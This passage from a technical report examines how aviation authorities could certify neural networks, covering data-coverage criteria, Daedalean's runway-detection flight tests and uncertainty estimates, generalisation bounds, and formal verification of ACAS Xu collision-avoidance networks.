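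A much weaker criterion requires only that every *pair* of intervals occur together somewhere in the data. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 100 combinations of intervals, and a few hundred well-chosen images can cover all 2,800 combinations. But a network may fail only when low sun, poor visibility and worn markings coincide, and pairwise coverage does not require the data to include that case.

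It is unclear which criterion EASA means. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) interpret objective LM-16 as expecting pairwise coverage. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, the same researchers require coverage of every combination. For the runway detector, the two criteria differ by a factor of about 36,000 before any cells are removed.

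### Filling 2.6 percent of the cells

The DLR researchers tried the stricter reading on VerticalCAS, a research system whose neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five parameters: the height difference between the aircraft (100 intervals), the climb rate of each aircraft (32 intervals each), the time to closest approach (60) and the previous advice (9). Multiplying these counts gives 55,296,000 cells.

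The researchers reduced this number in two steps. They first collapsed the previous advice and the other aircraft's climb rate, which never varied in their simulations, into one interval each, leaving 192,000 cells. They then removed cells in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, or are too far apart in height to meet in the time left, leaving 76,416. They compared these with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, each recording one moment of an encounter, but they do not give the number of encounters. The data filled 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.6 percent.

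They expected a low figure because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The useful result is the list of 74,415 empty cells, which they can turn into new simulations. The study reports no faults in the networks and could not have found any, because a cell counts as covered regardless of the networks' advice there.

The reductions are also less safe than the researchers suggest. A real intruder may climb or descend, and the networks' advice may depend on what they advised a second earlier. Even the rule about aircraft moving apart removes some dangerous cells. For example, an aircraft might be 30 feet below an intruder in level flight and descending at 300 feet per minute, ten seconds before their closest approach. It would be only 80 feet below the intruder when they pass, which is within the study's 100-foot threshold for a near collision.

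### Measuring whether data are representative

In their other study, Stefani and colleagues used data from the same simulation series, including data for a counterpart system that advises turns. They chose a target distribution for each of eight parameters, divided each parameter's range into intervals, and compared the share of the data in each interval with the target share.

The standard chi-squared test turned out to be unsuitable for this. It tests whether a difference could be due to chance, and with enough data it flags even trivial differences. Suppose the target is to have 50 percent of samples in the lower half of a range, and the data have 50.1 percent there. With 1,000 samples the test would not detect the difference, but with 1.97 million it would reject the data. The test also assumes that samples are independent, but successive moments of one flight are not.

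Stefani and colleagues therefore measured the size of the difference in two ways. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), where χ² is the chi-squared statistic and n the number of samples, so the amount of data no longer inflates it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ P·log(P/Q), where P is an interval's target share and Q its share of the data. An interval with no data would make the divergence infinite, so they gave each such interval a share of one in a million. Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The researchers set the rating limits themselves, since EASA has not specified any.

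| Parameter | Intervals filled | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical system* | | | |
| Height difference | 89.7% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own climb rate | 64.4% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal system* | | | |
| Distance | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
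| Bearing of intruder | 99.4% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95.3% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Intruder's speed | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters passed. The failures are hard to interpret because the targets were expert assumptions. For the height difference, the researchers assumed a broad bell curve, but most of the simulated aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in height. They accept that real encounters also concentrate at small height differences, so the problem may be in the target rather than the data. The researchers did not check the networks' advice, so this study also reports no faults.

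The two studies together show that measured coverage depends heavily on whether a developer counts parameters separately or in combination. Taken one at a time, the parameters of the vertical system look fairly well covered, with 64 to 100 percent of intervals filled. Similar data filled less than 4 percent of the cells when parameters were combined, even before the researchers removed the irrelevant cells.

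### From a covered cell to a safe one

Even a full table leaves out any parameter that nobody listed, as happened with MLEAP's speech recogniser. Its domain covered noise, accents, speech rates and the names of airport checkpoints, but not the microphone, which was one suspected cause when the Airbus model did badly on recordings from other airports. The best way to find such omissions is probably to test on data that other people have collected at other places with other equipment. If accuracy drops and none of the listed parameters can explain it, the list is missing a parameter.

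A single sample is also weak evidence about its cell. By the formula in the previous section, one correct answer shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate in the cell is below 95 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 independent samples, all answered correctly. The 76,416 cells of the collision avoidance study would therefore need 23 million samples, which a simulator can supply. The 12.8 million cells of the runway detector would need 3.8 billion images.

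Evidence from one cell can also count for neighbouring cells if the developer shows that the network's output changes slowly between them. For small networks, a mathematical proof may cover a whole cell at once, as a later section on collision avoidance explains. Developers can also take most of their samples from cells where an error would be dangerous.

### Whether simulated data are realistic

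Only simulation can supply that many samples. But a simulator's programmers usually work from the same list of parameters that defines the cells, so simulated data can fill the whole table without revealing that a parameter is missing. Neither DLR study tested whether its simulated encounters resemble real ones.

Artificial data may not help the network. In the inspection project, the consortium enlarged the set of photographs artificially, and LNE saw no change in how the network's neurons responded. In a separate experiment on pictures of clothing, adding altered copies improved performance at first but reduced it once they outnumbered the originals.

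A developer can check a simulator by recreating real flights in it. Suppose a camera records 300 approaches, and the developer simulates each one with the same position, weather and light. If the network fails to detect the runway on 6 simulated approaches and 24 real ones, the simulator is too easy. If it fails on 6 of each, the developer still has to check that they are the same 6 approaches. If they are different, the simulator matches the average difficulty of the real flights but not what makes particular approaches difficult, so there is little reason to trust its results for other conditions.

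Comparing a simulator with recorded flights gives evidence of its accuracy only near the conditions of those flights. Developers have the fewest recordings of rare and dangerous conditions, which are the ones they most need to simulate.

### Coverage evidence an authority could accept

An authority could still accept a coverage table as evidence that the developer tested widely, provided that separate evidence shows the network answered correctly. The MLEAP consortium proposes a modest first step, in which developers document how they dealt with completeness and representativeness, which methods they chose and why, and experts then judge whether that is enough. For a camera system of low criticality, a reasonable file might contain:

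- the list of parameters, the reasons for it, and results on independently collected data that could expose a missing one;
- coverage of every pair of intervals, and of every larger combination that the safety assessment identifies as dangerous;
- the number of samples and the error rate for each group of conditions, with real and simulated data kept apart;
- a list of the empty cells, each marked as impossible, irrelevant or untested.

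An authority could ask for more coverage when the inputs are a few numbers. A developer can feed VerticalCAS a point from each of its 55 million original cells without simulating a flight. At 10,000 points a second, this takes about an hour and a half, so there is little reason to drop parameters from the count. Checking the answers takes longer, but the developer can compare them with the tables that the networks replace.

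Some cells will stay untested for a camera-based system, and the simplest remedy is to exclude them from the approved domain. This works only for conditions that the aircraft or its crew can recognise, such as darkness or a runway missing from an approved list. Nobody may notice worn markings or an odd reflection until the aircraft is on approach, so for those conditions the developer has to collect the images or show that something else on the aircraft will catch the error.

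## Neural networks that find runways and other aircraft in camera images

Between 2019 and 2021 the Zurich company Daedalean worked with EASA and the FAA on systems that find runways and other aircraft in camera images. Its first project with EASA used landing guidance as its example and produced the W-shaped process. EASA published the results in March 2020 as *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, or CoDANN. The partners' second project, which ended in May 2021, dealt with detecting other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that they chose this example partly because it could help make aircraft more autonomous.

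The project with the FAA put the landing system on an aeroplane. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, training data and flights in 140 pages, far more than Collins has published about its cruise adviser. The FAA sponsored the report and released it in May 2022, but Daedalean wrote it, so most of the evidence comes from the system's developer.

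### From the camera to the pilot's display

Daedalean designed the landing system for small aircraft flying by day in good visibility. It gives guidance from 2 nautical miles before a hard-surface runway (3.7 km) down to 0.3 nautical miles (560 m), in these steps:

1. A camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second.
2. A neural network, the *detector*, draws a box around each runway and gives it a confidence score.
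3. A conventional program, the *tracker*, links the boxes from one image to the next and offers a runway for selection only after enough detections.
4. Once the pilot has selected a runway, the software cuts out that part of the image and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. Other neural networks, together called the *extractor*, turn it into six numbers that describe where the runway's edges and near end lie.
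5. A formula converts the six numbers, together with the runway's width from a database, into the aircraft's position and orientation.
6. A conventional filter smooths the result, and the display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path.

Only steps 2 and 4 use learned components. The formula needs the runway's width because a narrow runway nearby looks the same as a wide one farther away. If the database lists a 23-metre runway as 25 metres wide, every calculated distance and height will be about 9 percent too large, although the angles will still be correct.

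The display also draws the runway's outline from the six numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if the outline looks right, the calculated position must be right, provided the runway width is correct. This is a good check against gross mistakes, but it is weaker at long range, where the runway's two edges are almost parallel in the image and a small error in the angle between them can cause a large error in position.

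The traffic detection system also combines a network that finds objects with a conventional tracker. In some ways, detecting traffic is harder than finding runways. The landing system can reject a supposed runway that is not in its database, but no such list exists for other aircraft. Distant aircraft also look tiny in the image. If an image 4,096 pixels wide spans 60 degrees, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 13 pixels wide at a distance of 3 km.

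### What the conventional software can correct

The tracker is good at removing random errors. Suppose the detector reports a nonexistent runway in 10 percent of images, each time at a random spot, and the tracker requires five detections in a row within one particular hundredth of the image. The chance of a false track there is then (0.1 × 0.01)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. But if an object looks like a runway in every image, the tracker will confirm it as readily as a real one. During the flight tests, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway.

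The filter in step 6 is a *Kalman filter*. It predicts the aircraft's position from its previous movement, then shifts that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. In one dimension, the shift is the difference between the measurement and the prediction multiplied by K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is a measure of typical error.

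For example, suppose the filter predicts a height of 300 feet with a standard deviation of 10 feet, and the next image gives 330 feet. If the extractor's output implies a standard deviation of 30 feet for the new measurement, K is 0.1 and the filter's estimate is 303 feet. If it implies 5 feet, K is 0.8 and the estimate is 324 feet. The filter can therefore give little weight to a bad measurement only when the networks assign it a large enough uncertainty.

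It also assumes that errors in successive images are independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the extractor's errors typically persisted for about three seconds, or 18 images. A filter that treats 18 nearly identical errors as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in its result. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated approaches, 20 times each, but gave every image an independent error, so the smooth guidance they obtained is probably too favourable. They acknowledge the problem and suggest using a filter designed for correlated errors.

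### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021 Daedalean and its partner Avidyne, an American avionics maker, flew the system on a Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing. FAA staff came along as observers. The aircraft made 18 test approaches on two flights, one around midday and one in the evening.

| Flight | Runway | Test approaches | Earlier approaches collected for training | Result |
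|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | Sebastian 10 | 4 | 25 | Guidance on all four, with brief losses during deliberate sharp turns |
| Midday | Vero Beach 12L | 4 | None | Worked on two and failed to lock onto the runway on two |
| Evening | Vero Beach 12R | 3 | None | Guidance on all three, despite sun glare |
| Evening | Sebastian 23 | 7 | 2 | Guidance began later as the light faded, but always more than 1 nautical mile out |

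Each flight ended with a landing at Melbourne, Florida. The system worked on the daytime landing but found no runway on the evening one, when the light was well below the system's operating limits. The FAA pilots said they could see the runway that evening. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its images darker than the pilots' view.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. In a company announcement that AVweb published as *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), Daedalean's chief executive adds that the system spotted a runway from almost 5 km away without having been trained on it. These are good results for a prototype, especially since five of the seven approaches to runways that the networks had not been trained on succeeded. But all seven were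 at one airport, in the region where Daedalean had gathered training data for the tests. Even 18 approaches without a failure would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 15 percent.

Several failures had little to do with the networks. The system lost track of the runway during sharp turns because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds, and Daedalean expected faster hardware to fix this. On one approach to Vero Beach 12R, the estimated distance and height were slightly too low because the database had the wrong runway width, which would have caused the same error even with a perfect network.

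The two failures at Vero Beach 12L are more worrying. A parallel runway came into view first, and the system did not track the right one. According to the report's main text, the system's uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance, which is the safe outcome. But an appendix, which labels the approaches and runways differently, describes two approaches on which the system tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance.

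For certification, Balduzzi and colleagues class lost guidance as a minor failure condition because the pilot can land by eye. They class wrong guidance without a warning as major, which puts the guidance function at level C. If the same system steered an aircraft without a pilot, unnoticed wrong guidance could cause it to fly into the ground, and the function would need level A.

### How sure the network is

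The extractor gives an uncertainty with each of its six numbers. Some of this uncertainty, called *aleatoric*, comes from the image itself, because a distant or hazy runway is hard for anyone to measure. The rest, called *epistemic*, comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and it should be large for a kind of runway that was rare in training.

Daedalean trained the networks to estimate the aleatoric part by penalising both large errors and badly chosen uncertainties. For a single number, leaving out a constant, the penalty is

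log σ + e² / (2σ²)

where e is the error and σ the standard deviation that the network gives. If the error is 2 degrees, the penalty is 7.3 when σ is 0.5, 1.2 when σ is 2, and 2.3 when σ is 10. The network therefore does best by matching σ to its typical error on similar images.

To estimate the epistemic part, Daedalean ran four networks with the same design but different starting weights. The combined variance is the average of the four variances plus the variance of the four answers. For example, if all four networks give a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees and their answers are 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 degrees, the combined standard deviation is 0.21 degrees. If the answers are instead 1, 3, 5 and 7 degrees, it rises to 2.2 degrees.

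The weakness of this method is that four similar networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake, in which case their answers agree and the combined uncertainty stays small. Balduzzi and colleagues cite research in which different starting weights led to different errors, but say that a full assessment would have to confirm this for their own networks.

They also published a direct check of the uncertainty figures. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent should be smaller than the standard deviation given for each. The table shows the results for the angle between the runway's edges, which strongly affects the calculated position.

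| Images | Median error | 95 percent of errors below | Errors within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images left out of training | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 0.5° | 2.0° | 77% |
| New approaches, Florida | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
| Runways left out of training | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

The top row makes the system look more accurate than it is, because many of those images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. On runways left out of training, the median error was about four times as large, and the stated uncertainty was far too small. A Kalman filter would therefore give these measurements too much weight just when their errors are larger. The figures may describe only one of the four networks, in which case disagreement among the four would add some uncertainty.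 They also come from one point in training, after 275 of a possible 1,000 rounds.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the extractor had memorised some aspects of the training runways, and they propose collecting data from more runways, simplifying the network or varying the images more. They also tested which parts of an image the extractor relied on. In nearly all cases, blurring the runway increased the error much more than blurring the background. This makes gross mistakes, such as measuring a road beside the runway, seem less likely, but a network that relies on the right part of the image can still measure the runway badly.

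### Images the system was not designed for

The evidence about a network applies only to images from its operational design domain. Images from outside that domain are called *out-of-distribution*, and a separate check should stop the system from using them. Cima and colleagues call this check essential for any guarantee about the network's performance on new data.

Daedalean planned conventional checks for the simpler cases. The software measures each image's brightness, contrast and sharpness and rejects images that fall outside set limits. It also uses a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors to check that the aircraft is where the system is supposed to work. But the project was also assessing the system as a backup for satellite navigation, and the position check may be unavailable or wrong when that backup is needed.

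In another check, the software rejects an image if the combined uncertainty of the four networks exceeds a threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this check on image crops that the detector had wrongly identified as runways. At the chosen threshold, they report a recall of 96.4 percent and a precision of 98.6 percent. Recall rises as the threshold becomes more lenient, so these figures must mean that the check accepted 96.4 percent of the valid images and 98.6 percent of the images it accepted were valid.

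The share of false runways that the check caught matters more, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate it. If the test contained 2,000 valid images and 100 false runways, the check let about 27 false runways through and caught only 73 percent. If the test contained 2,000 false runways instead of 100, and the check let 27 through, it caught almost 99 percent.

False runways are only one kind of unsuitable image. A real runway with unusual markings is harder to reject, because the networks may produce similar wrong measurements. The results for runways left out of training suggest that this can happen. Daedalean had not finished the out-of-distribution check by March 2021 and switched it off for the flights. Balduzzi and colleagues say the later version easily rejects the false track from one of the flawed approaches, but they did not repeat the flights with the check running.

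### Two kinds of generalisation bound

EASA's objectives ask for a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data, and in its presentation of the first project EASA calls this guarantee crucial to learning assurance. The usual limits start from a simple case. Suppose that a finished network has a true error rate e, and that testers measure an error rate ê on n independent images that played no part in its development. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by more than ε:

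P(|ê − e| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 100,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0043, or 0.43 percentage points. If the network gets 1 percent of the test images wrong, its true error rate is between 0.57 and 1.43 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

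This formula does not work for the training images, because training selects a network precisely for doing well on them. One remedy is to require that the limit hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are |H| of these, the chance that the data are misleading about at least one of them is at most |H| times as large as before. The limit becomes

ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

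A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln|H|, the natural logarithm of that number, is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, ε, the limit on the difference between the true and measured error rates, is about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. This limit is useless because the difference can't exceed 100 percentage points. Reducing the limit to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

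The limit is so loose because the count includes vast numbers of networks that training would never produce. Researchers have found tighter limits, for example by using the fact that many trained networks can be compressed without losing much accuracy. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one such result for ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. It guarantees an accuracy of a little over 5 percent for a network that achieved 65 percent. They recommend taking the performance figure from separate test data and using the theoretical limits to look for signs that a network is too complex for its data.

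The test-based limit still holds after some reuse of the test images. If developers compare 100 finished networks on them and keep the best, they add ln 100 to the formula, which raises the limit from 0.43 to 0.64 percentage points. The formula no longer applies if they study the errors, retrain and test on the same images again, as the sign reader's developers did.

### Applying a bound to the landing system

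Balduzzi and colleagues adapted the test-based approach to a system that makes measurements instead of giving right or wrong answers. They divided each error by the standard deviation that the networks gave for it, and assumed that the results follow a bell curve. They calculated that with a million test images, the chance that the average of these scaled errors would differ from its true value by more than about 0.03 is at most one in ten million.

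The calculation is only an illustration, because Daedalean had no test set. It used validation sets of about 2,000 images each, which it had also used during development, and assumed that a million new images would give the same averages. It also left out one runway where the errors were clearly biased, but a bound for unfamiliar runways has to cover such cases.

Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of approaches at six images a second, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. Since errors persist for about three seconds, those images would provide only as much information as roughly 55,000 independent ones. Even that figure is too high, because the three-second estimate comes from a calculation that first subtracts each approach's average error. It therefore ignores errors that last for the whole approach, such as those caused by an unfamiliar runway.

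A limit on the average error also does not rule out rare, large errors. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the scaled errors departed from the bell curve mainly at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are.

Counting wrong answers instead does not solve this problem. If a network made no errors on 100,000 independent images, the zero-failure formula used for the braking system would give an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on its error rate. At six images a second, a network with that error rate would make a mistake about every hour and a half. The tracker and filter could absorb isolated mistakes, but the test would not show that the mistakes are isolated.

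These limits also require representative test images. A very tight limit calculated from images of the training runways would have been wrong for the runways that Daedalean left out of training. More images of the same runways would have tightened the limit without making it more correct for other runways.

### From a research system to PilotEye

Balduzzi and colleagues describe their work as a detailed overview and not as a full certification exercise. As research it succeeded, because it took a real system through most of the W-shaped process and exposed specific problems. An applicant for approval would still need several things that the study did not provide:

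- a separate test set, with enough unfamiliar runways to measure how much the errors vary from one to another;
- results from the final hardware and software, since the flights used a commercial graphics processor and experimental code that Daedalean had not written to meet DO-178C;
- data that fill the known gaps, which included poor weather, desert surroundings, runways wider than 50 metres and about 300 of the 1,000 cells into which the researchers had divided the aircraft's position;
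- flights with the out-of-distribution check switched on, including approaches with parallel runways and misleading objects in view.

Researchers can demonstrate a calculation on a validation set instead of a test set if they say so, as Daedalean did. An authority has to decide about a particular product, and a demonstration of the method doesn't give it a performance figure for that product. The missing work is expensive, but most of it is ordinary testing. It is harder to decide how many new runways would be enough, because neither the bounds nor the W-shaped process gives a number.

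Daedalean and Avidyne planned to bring to market a different system, PilotEye, which uses a neural network to detect objects and make pilots more aware of their surroundings. In *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, apparently written in 2024, Warwick reported that Daedalean expected certification by the end of that year or early in 2025. PilotEye would have been the first cockpit equipment with machine learning to be certified. It is uncertain whether it has since been approved, though EASA's September 2026 overview lists no approved AI system.

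Daedalean has since been sold. *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (Alcock, 2025) reported that the European drone maker Destinus agreed on 5 August to buy the company for about $225 million in cash and stock. ASDNews (2025) reported in December that the purchase was complete. Daedalean's civil work was to continue, while Destinus would speed up defence uses such as navigation without satellite signals and sensors that guide interceptors to their targets. The sale does not show how the PilotEye project went. Military aircraft fall outside EASA's civil rules, so the defence work could give Daedalean more flying experience without producing the evidence a civil authority would need.

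## Collision avoidance with small neural networks: proof and exhaustive checking

Daedalean could test its landing networks only on a sample of the images an aircraft might encounter. Other networks take only a few numbers as input, and a precomputed table gives the right answer for each listed combination. Engineers can then check the network against every entry, or prove that it behaves correctly over a range of inputs. Much of this research uses ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was also a test case in MLEAP.

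### From a table to 45 networks

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Engineers designed the ACAS X family to replace it, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. The designers used a computer to generate the rules for these turns rather than writing them by hand. They modelled encounters as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action can lead to several situations, each with a known probability. The computer then calculated the expected penalty for each action in each situation, counting both collisions and unnecessary alerts.

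The resulting table has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each combination of inputs, the table scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. The other four are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

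In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) count nearly 90 million combinations for each of the five possible previous pieces of advice. Each of the five has its own 944 MB table, so together they take up 4.7 GB, while one current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous pieces of advice. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and produces the five scores. Together the networks need less than 3 MB, compared with over 2 GB for the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks of this kind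 performed as well as the original table in simulated encounters.

Boniol and colleagues compared the networks' answers with the tables entry by entry, using one network for each previous piece of advice. The networks agreed with 92 to 99 percent of the entries that say "clear of conflict", but with only 57 to 70 percent of those that call for a turn. An overall accuracy figure hides the lower agreement on turns because "clear of conflict" fills most of the table. The turn figures do not distinguish a weak turn given in place of a strong one from a turn the wrong way. Some of the disagreement may come from different versions of the system, because these tables have ten values for the time and the networks were built around nine.

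### Proof on a network with two units

*Formal verification* means proving that a program has a stated property for every allowed input. Suppose a made-up network takes the distance d to an intruder in kilometres:

```
a = max(0, d - 1.4)
b = max(0, 1.6 - d)
score = a + b - 0.3        # advise a turn if score > 0
```

The property is that the network advises a turn at every distance from 0 to 3 km. Tests at 0, 1, 2 and 3 km give scores of 1.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.3, so all four pass.

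The two units a and b are ReLUs. Each is either on and passes its sum through, or off and gives zero, so there are four cases. In each case, the network is a linear formula whose lowest value is easy to find.

| Unit a | Unit b | Distances where this happens | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0 to 1.4 km | 1.3 − d | −0.1 |
| On | On | 1.4 to 1.6 km | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| On | Off | 1.6 to 3 km | d − 1.7 | −0.1 |
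| Off | Off | None | – | – |

The property is false. A distance of 1.5 km is a *counter-example*, an allowed input that violates the property. The network issues no advisory anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 km. If retraining changed the 0.3 to 0.1, every score would rise by 0.2 and the lowest would be 0.1. The same four cases would then prove the property for every distance in the range, including those nobody tested. The proof would not rule out needless turns at 10 km, because the property doesn't cover them.

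Each extra unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most can be skipped, either because they are impossible, like the last row of the table, or because limits on the inputs rule them out. For example, if the property covered only the first kilometre, unit a would be off throughout and half the cases would disappear. But Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

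### Reluplex

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It searches for a counter-example to the property being checked, and at first allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times. Often, after splits on about a tenth of the units, the limits on the inputs determined whether each of the others was on or off. If the search covers every possibility without finding a counter-example, the property holds.

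Katz and colleagues tried ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks.

| | Property (simplified) | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | For the same intruder, "clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Never "clear" with an intruder close ahead and approaching | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
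| 4 | Never "clear" with a slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way | Proved for 42 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Strong right for a near intruder approaching from the left | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| 6 | "Clear" for an intruder far enough away | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7 | No strong turn when vertical separation is large | No answer for 1 | – |
| 8 | With large vertical separation after a weak left, "clear" or weak left again | Violated by 1 | 11 hours |
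| 9 | Strong left for a certain nearby intruder, even after a weak right | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | "Clear" for a far-away intruder, after a strong left | Proved for 1 | 6 hours |

The two properties were violated for different reasons. The researchers decided that the behaviour that violated property 2 was acceptable and that the property itself was wrong, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 was violated because the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

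Boniol and colleagues later tested the ten properties on the tables themselves and report that several fail, including some that Reluplex had proved for networks. I would give this conflict little weight. Katz and colleagues proved property 5 only for a network used after "clear of conflict", and the table for that case also has the property. The property fails only in the tables used after a right turn. Property 1 limits a score, but Boniol and colleagues' compressed tables hold only the winning advice, so they must have tested something slightly different. The results still show that a property can look obvious and be wrong for part of the system.

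### What verification tools can do now

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. In the result lists of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), most tools needed between one second and a little over a minute for a typical ACAS Xu proof. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network for property 1. The hardware and the problems differ, but verifying small networks of this kind is no longer seriously difficult.

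Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and much larger networks, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The practical limit that *Bounding the Black Box* gives for formal proof, a few thousand neurons, is out of date. For one set of image networks with around 20 layers, the problem's proposers left out images as too easy if an older, simpler method could already verify them.

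But the properties checked for these large networks are limited. Usually, the property is that the label of one particular picture stays the same when its pixels change slightly. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are deliberately shallow and narrow, and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

Collins Aerospace provided a problem that is more useful for aviation, in which networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from a series of sensor readings. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to stay within a given range when the inputs stay within theirs, and others concern how the estimate responds to a steady shift in the readings. An engineer can write such requirements before seeing the network, which is harder to do when the input is an image.

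Proving that a network has no counter-examples is also easier than counting them. *Bounding the Black Box* describes tests in which an exact count took hours on ACAS Xu networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Random sampling came within 1 percent of the exact figure in under 16 minutes.

### Networks with stored corrections

Proving ten properties does not show that a network matches the table's advice everywhere. In 2021 Damour and colleagues proposed combining the network with part of the table to handle the network's errors. They divided the input space into boxes whose edges are the table's grid values, and used verification tools to check whether every output the network could produce inside a box was consistent with the table. If the tools could not confirm this, the system stored the table's entries for that box. In flight, a simple program looks for a stored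 entry first and uses the network only if there is none.

If the boxes for the made-up network are 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 km, the proof succeeds for the first and last, and the system stores "turn" for the middle one. The network can stay as it is, because the system never uses it between 1 and 2 km.

Damour and colleagues applied this to a slice of ACAS Xu with fixed speeds and a fixed time, which still gave 304,000 boxes. The networks agreed with the table on about 95 percent of the boxes. Later papers give different figures for the memory the result needs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives at least 122 MB, nearly all of it for the networks, while Boniol and colleagues give about 65 MB.

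### A sweep of 39 million points

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at DLR, replaces the proofs with an exhaustive check. After training a network, they ran it on every point of the table's grid and stored a correction wherever its advice was wrong. The networks and these corrections together form a "Safety Net".

The study used two simplified, open-source systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. It trained the networks on the whole table and kept nothing back for testing. Overfitting does no harm here because the network only has to memorise a finite list, but keeping back no test data would be a serious mistake for a runway detector. The study tried several designs, trained each network five times and kept the best.

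| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points, all networks | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks were right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections needed (calculated from the rows above) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
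| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

During the design trials, a typical vertical network made far fewer errors than a typical horizontal one. A few poor networks may therefore account for most of the vertical corrections, and retraining those networks would be an obvious next step.

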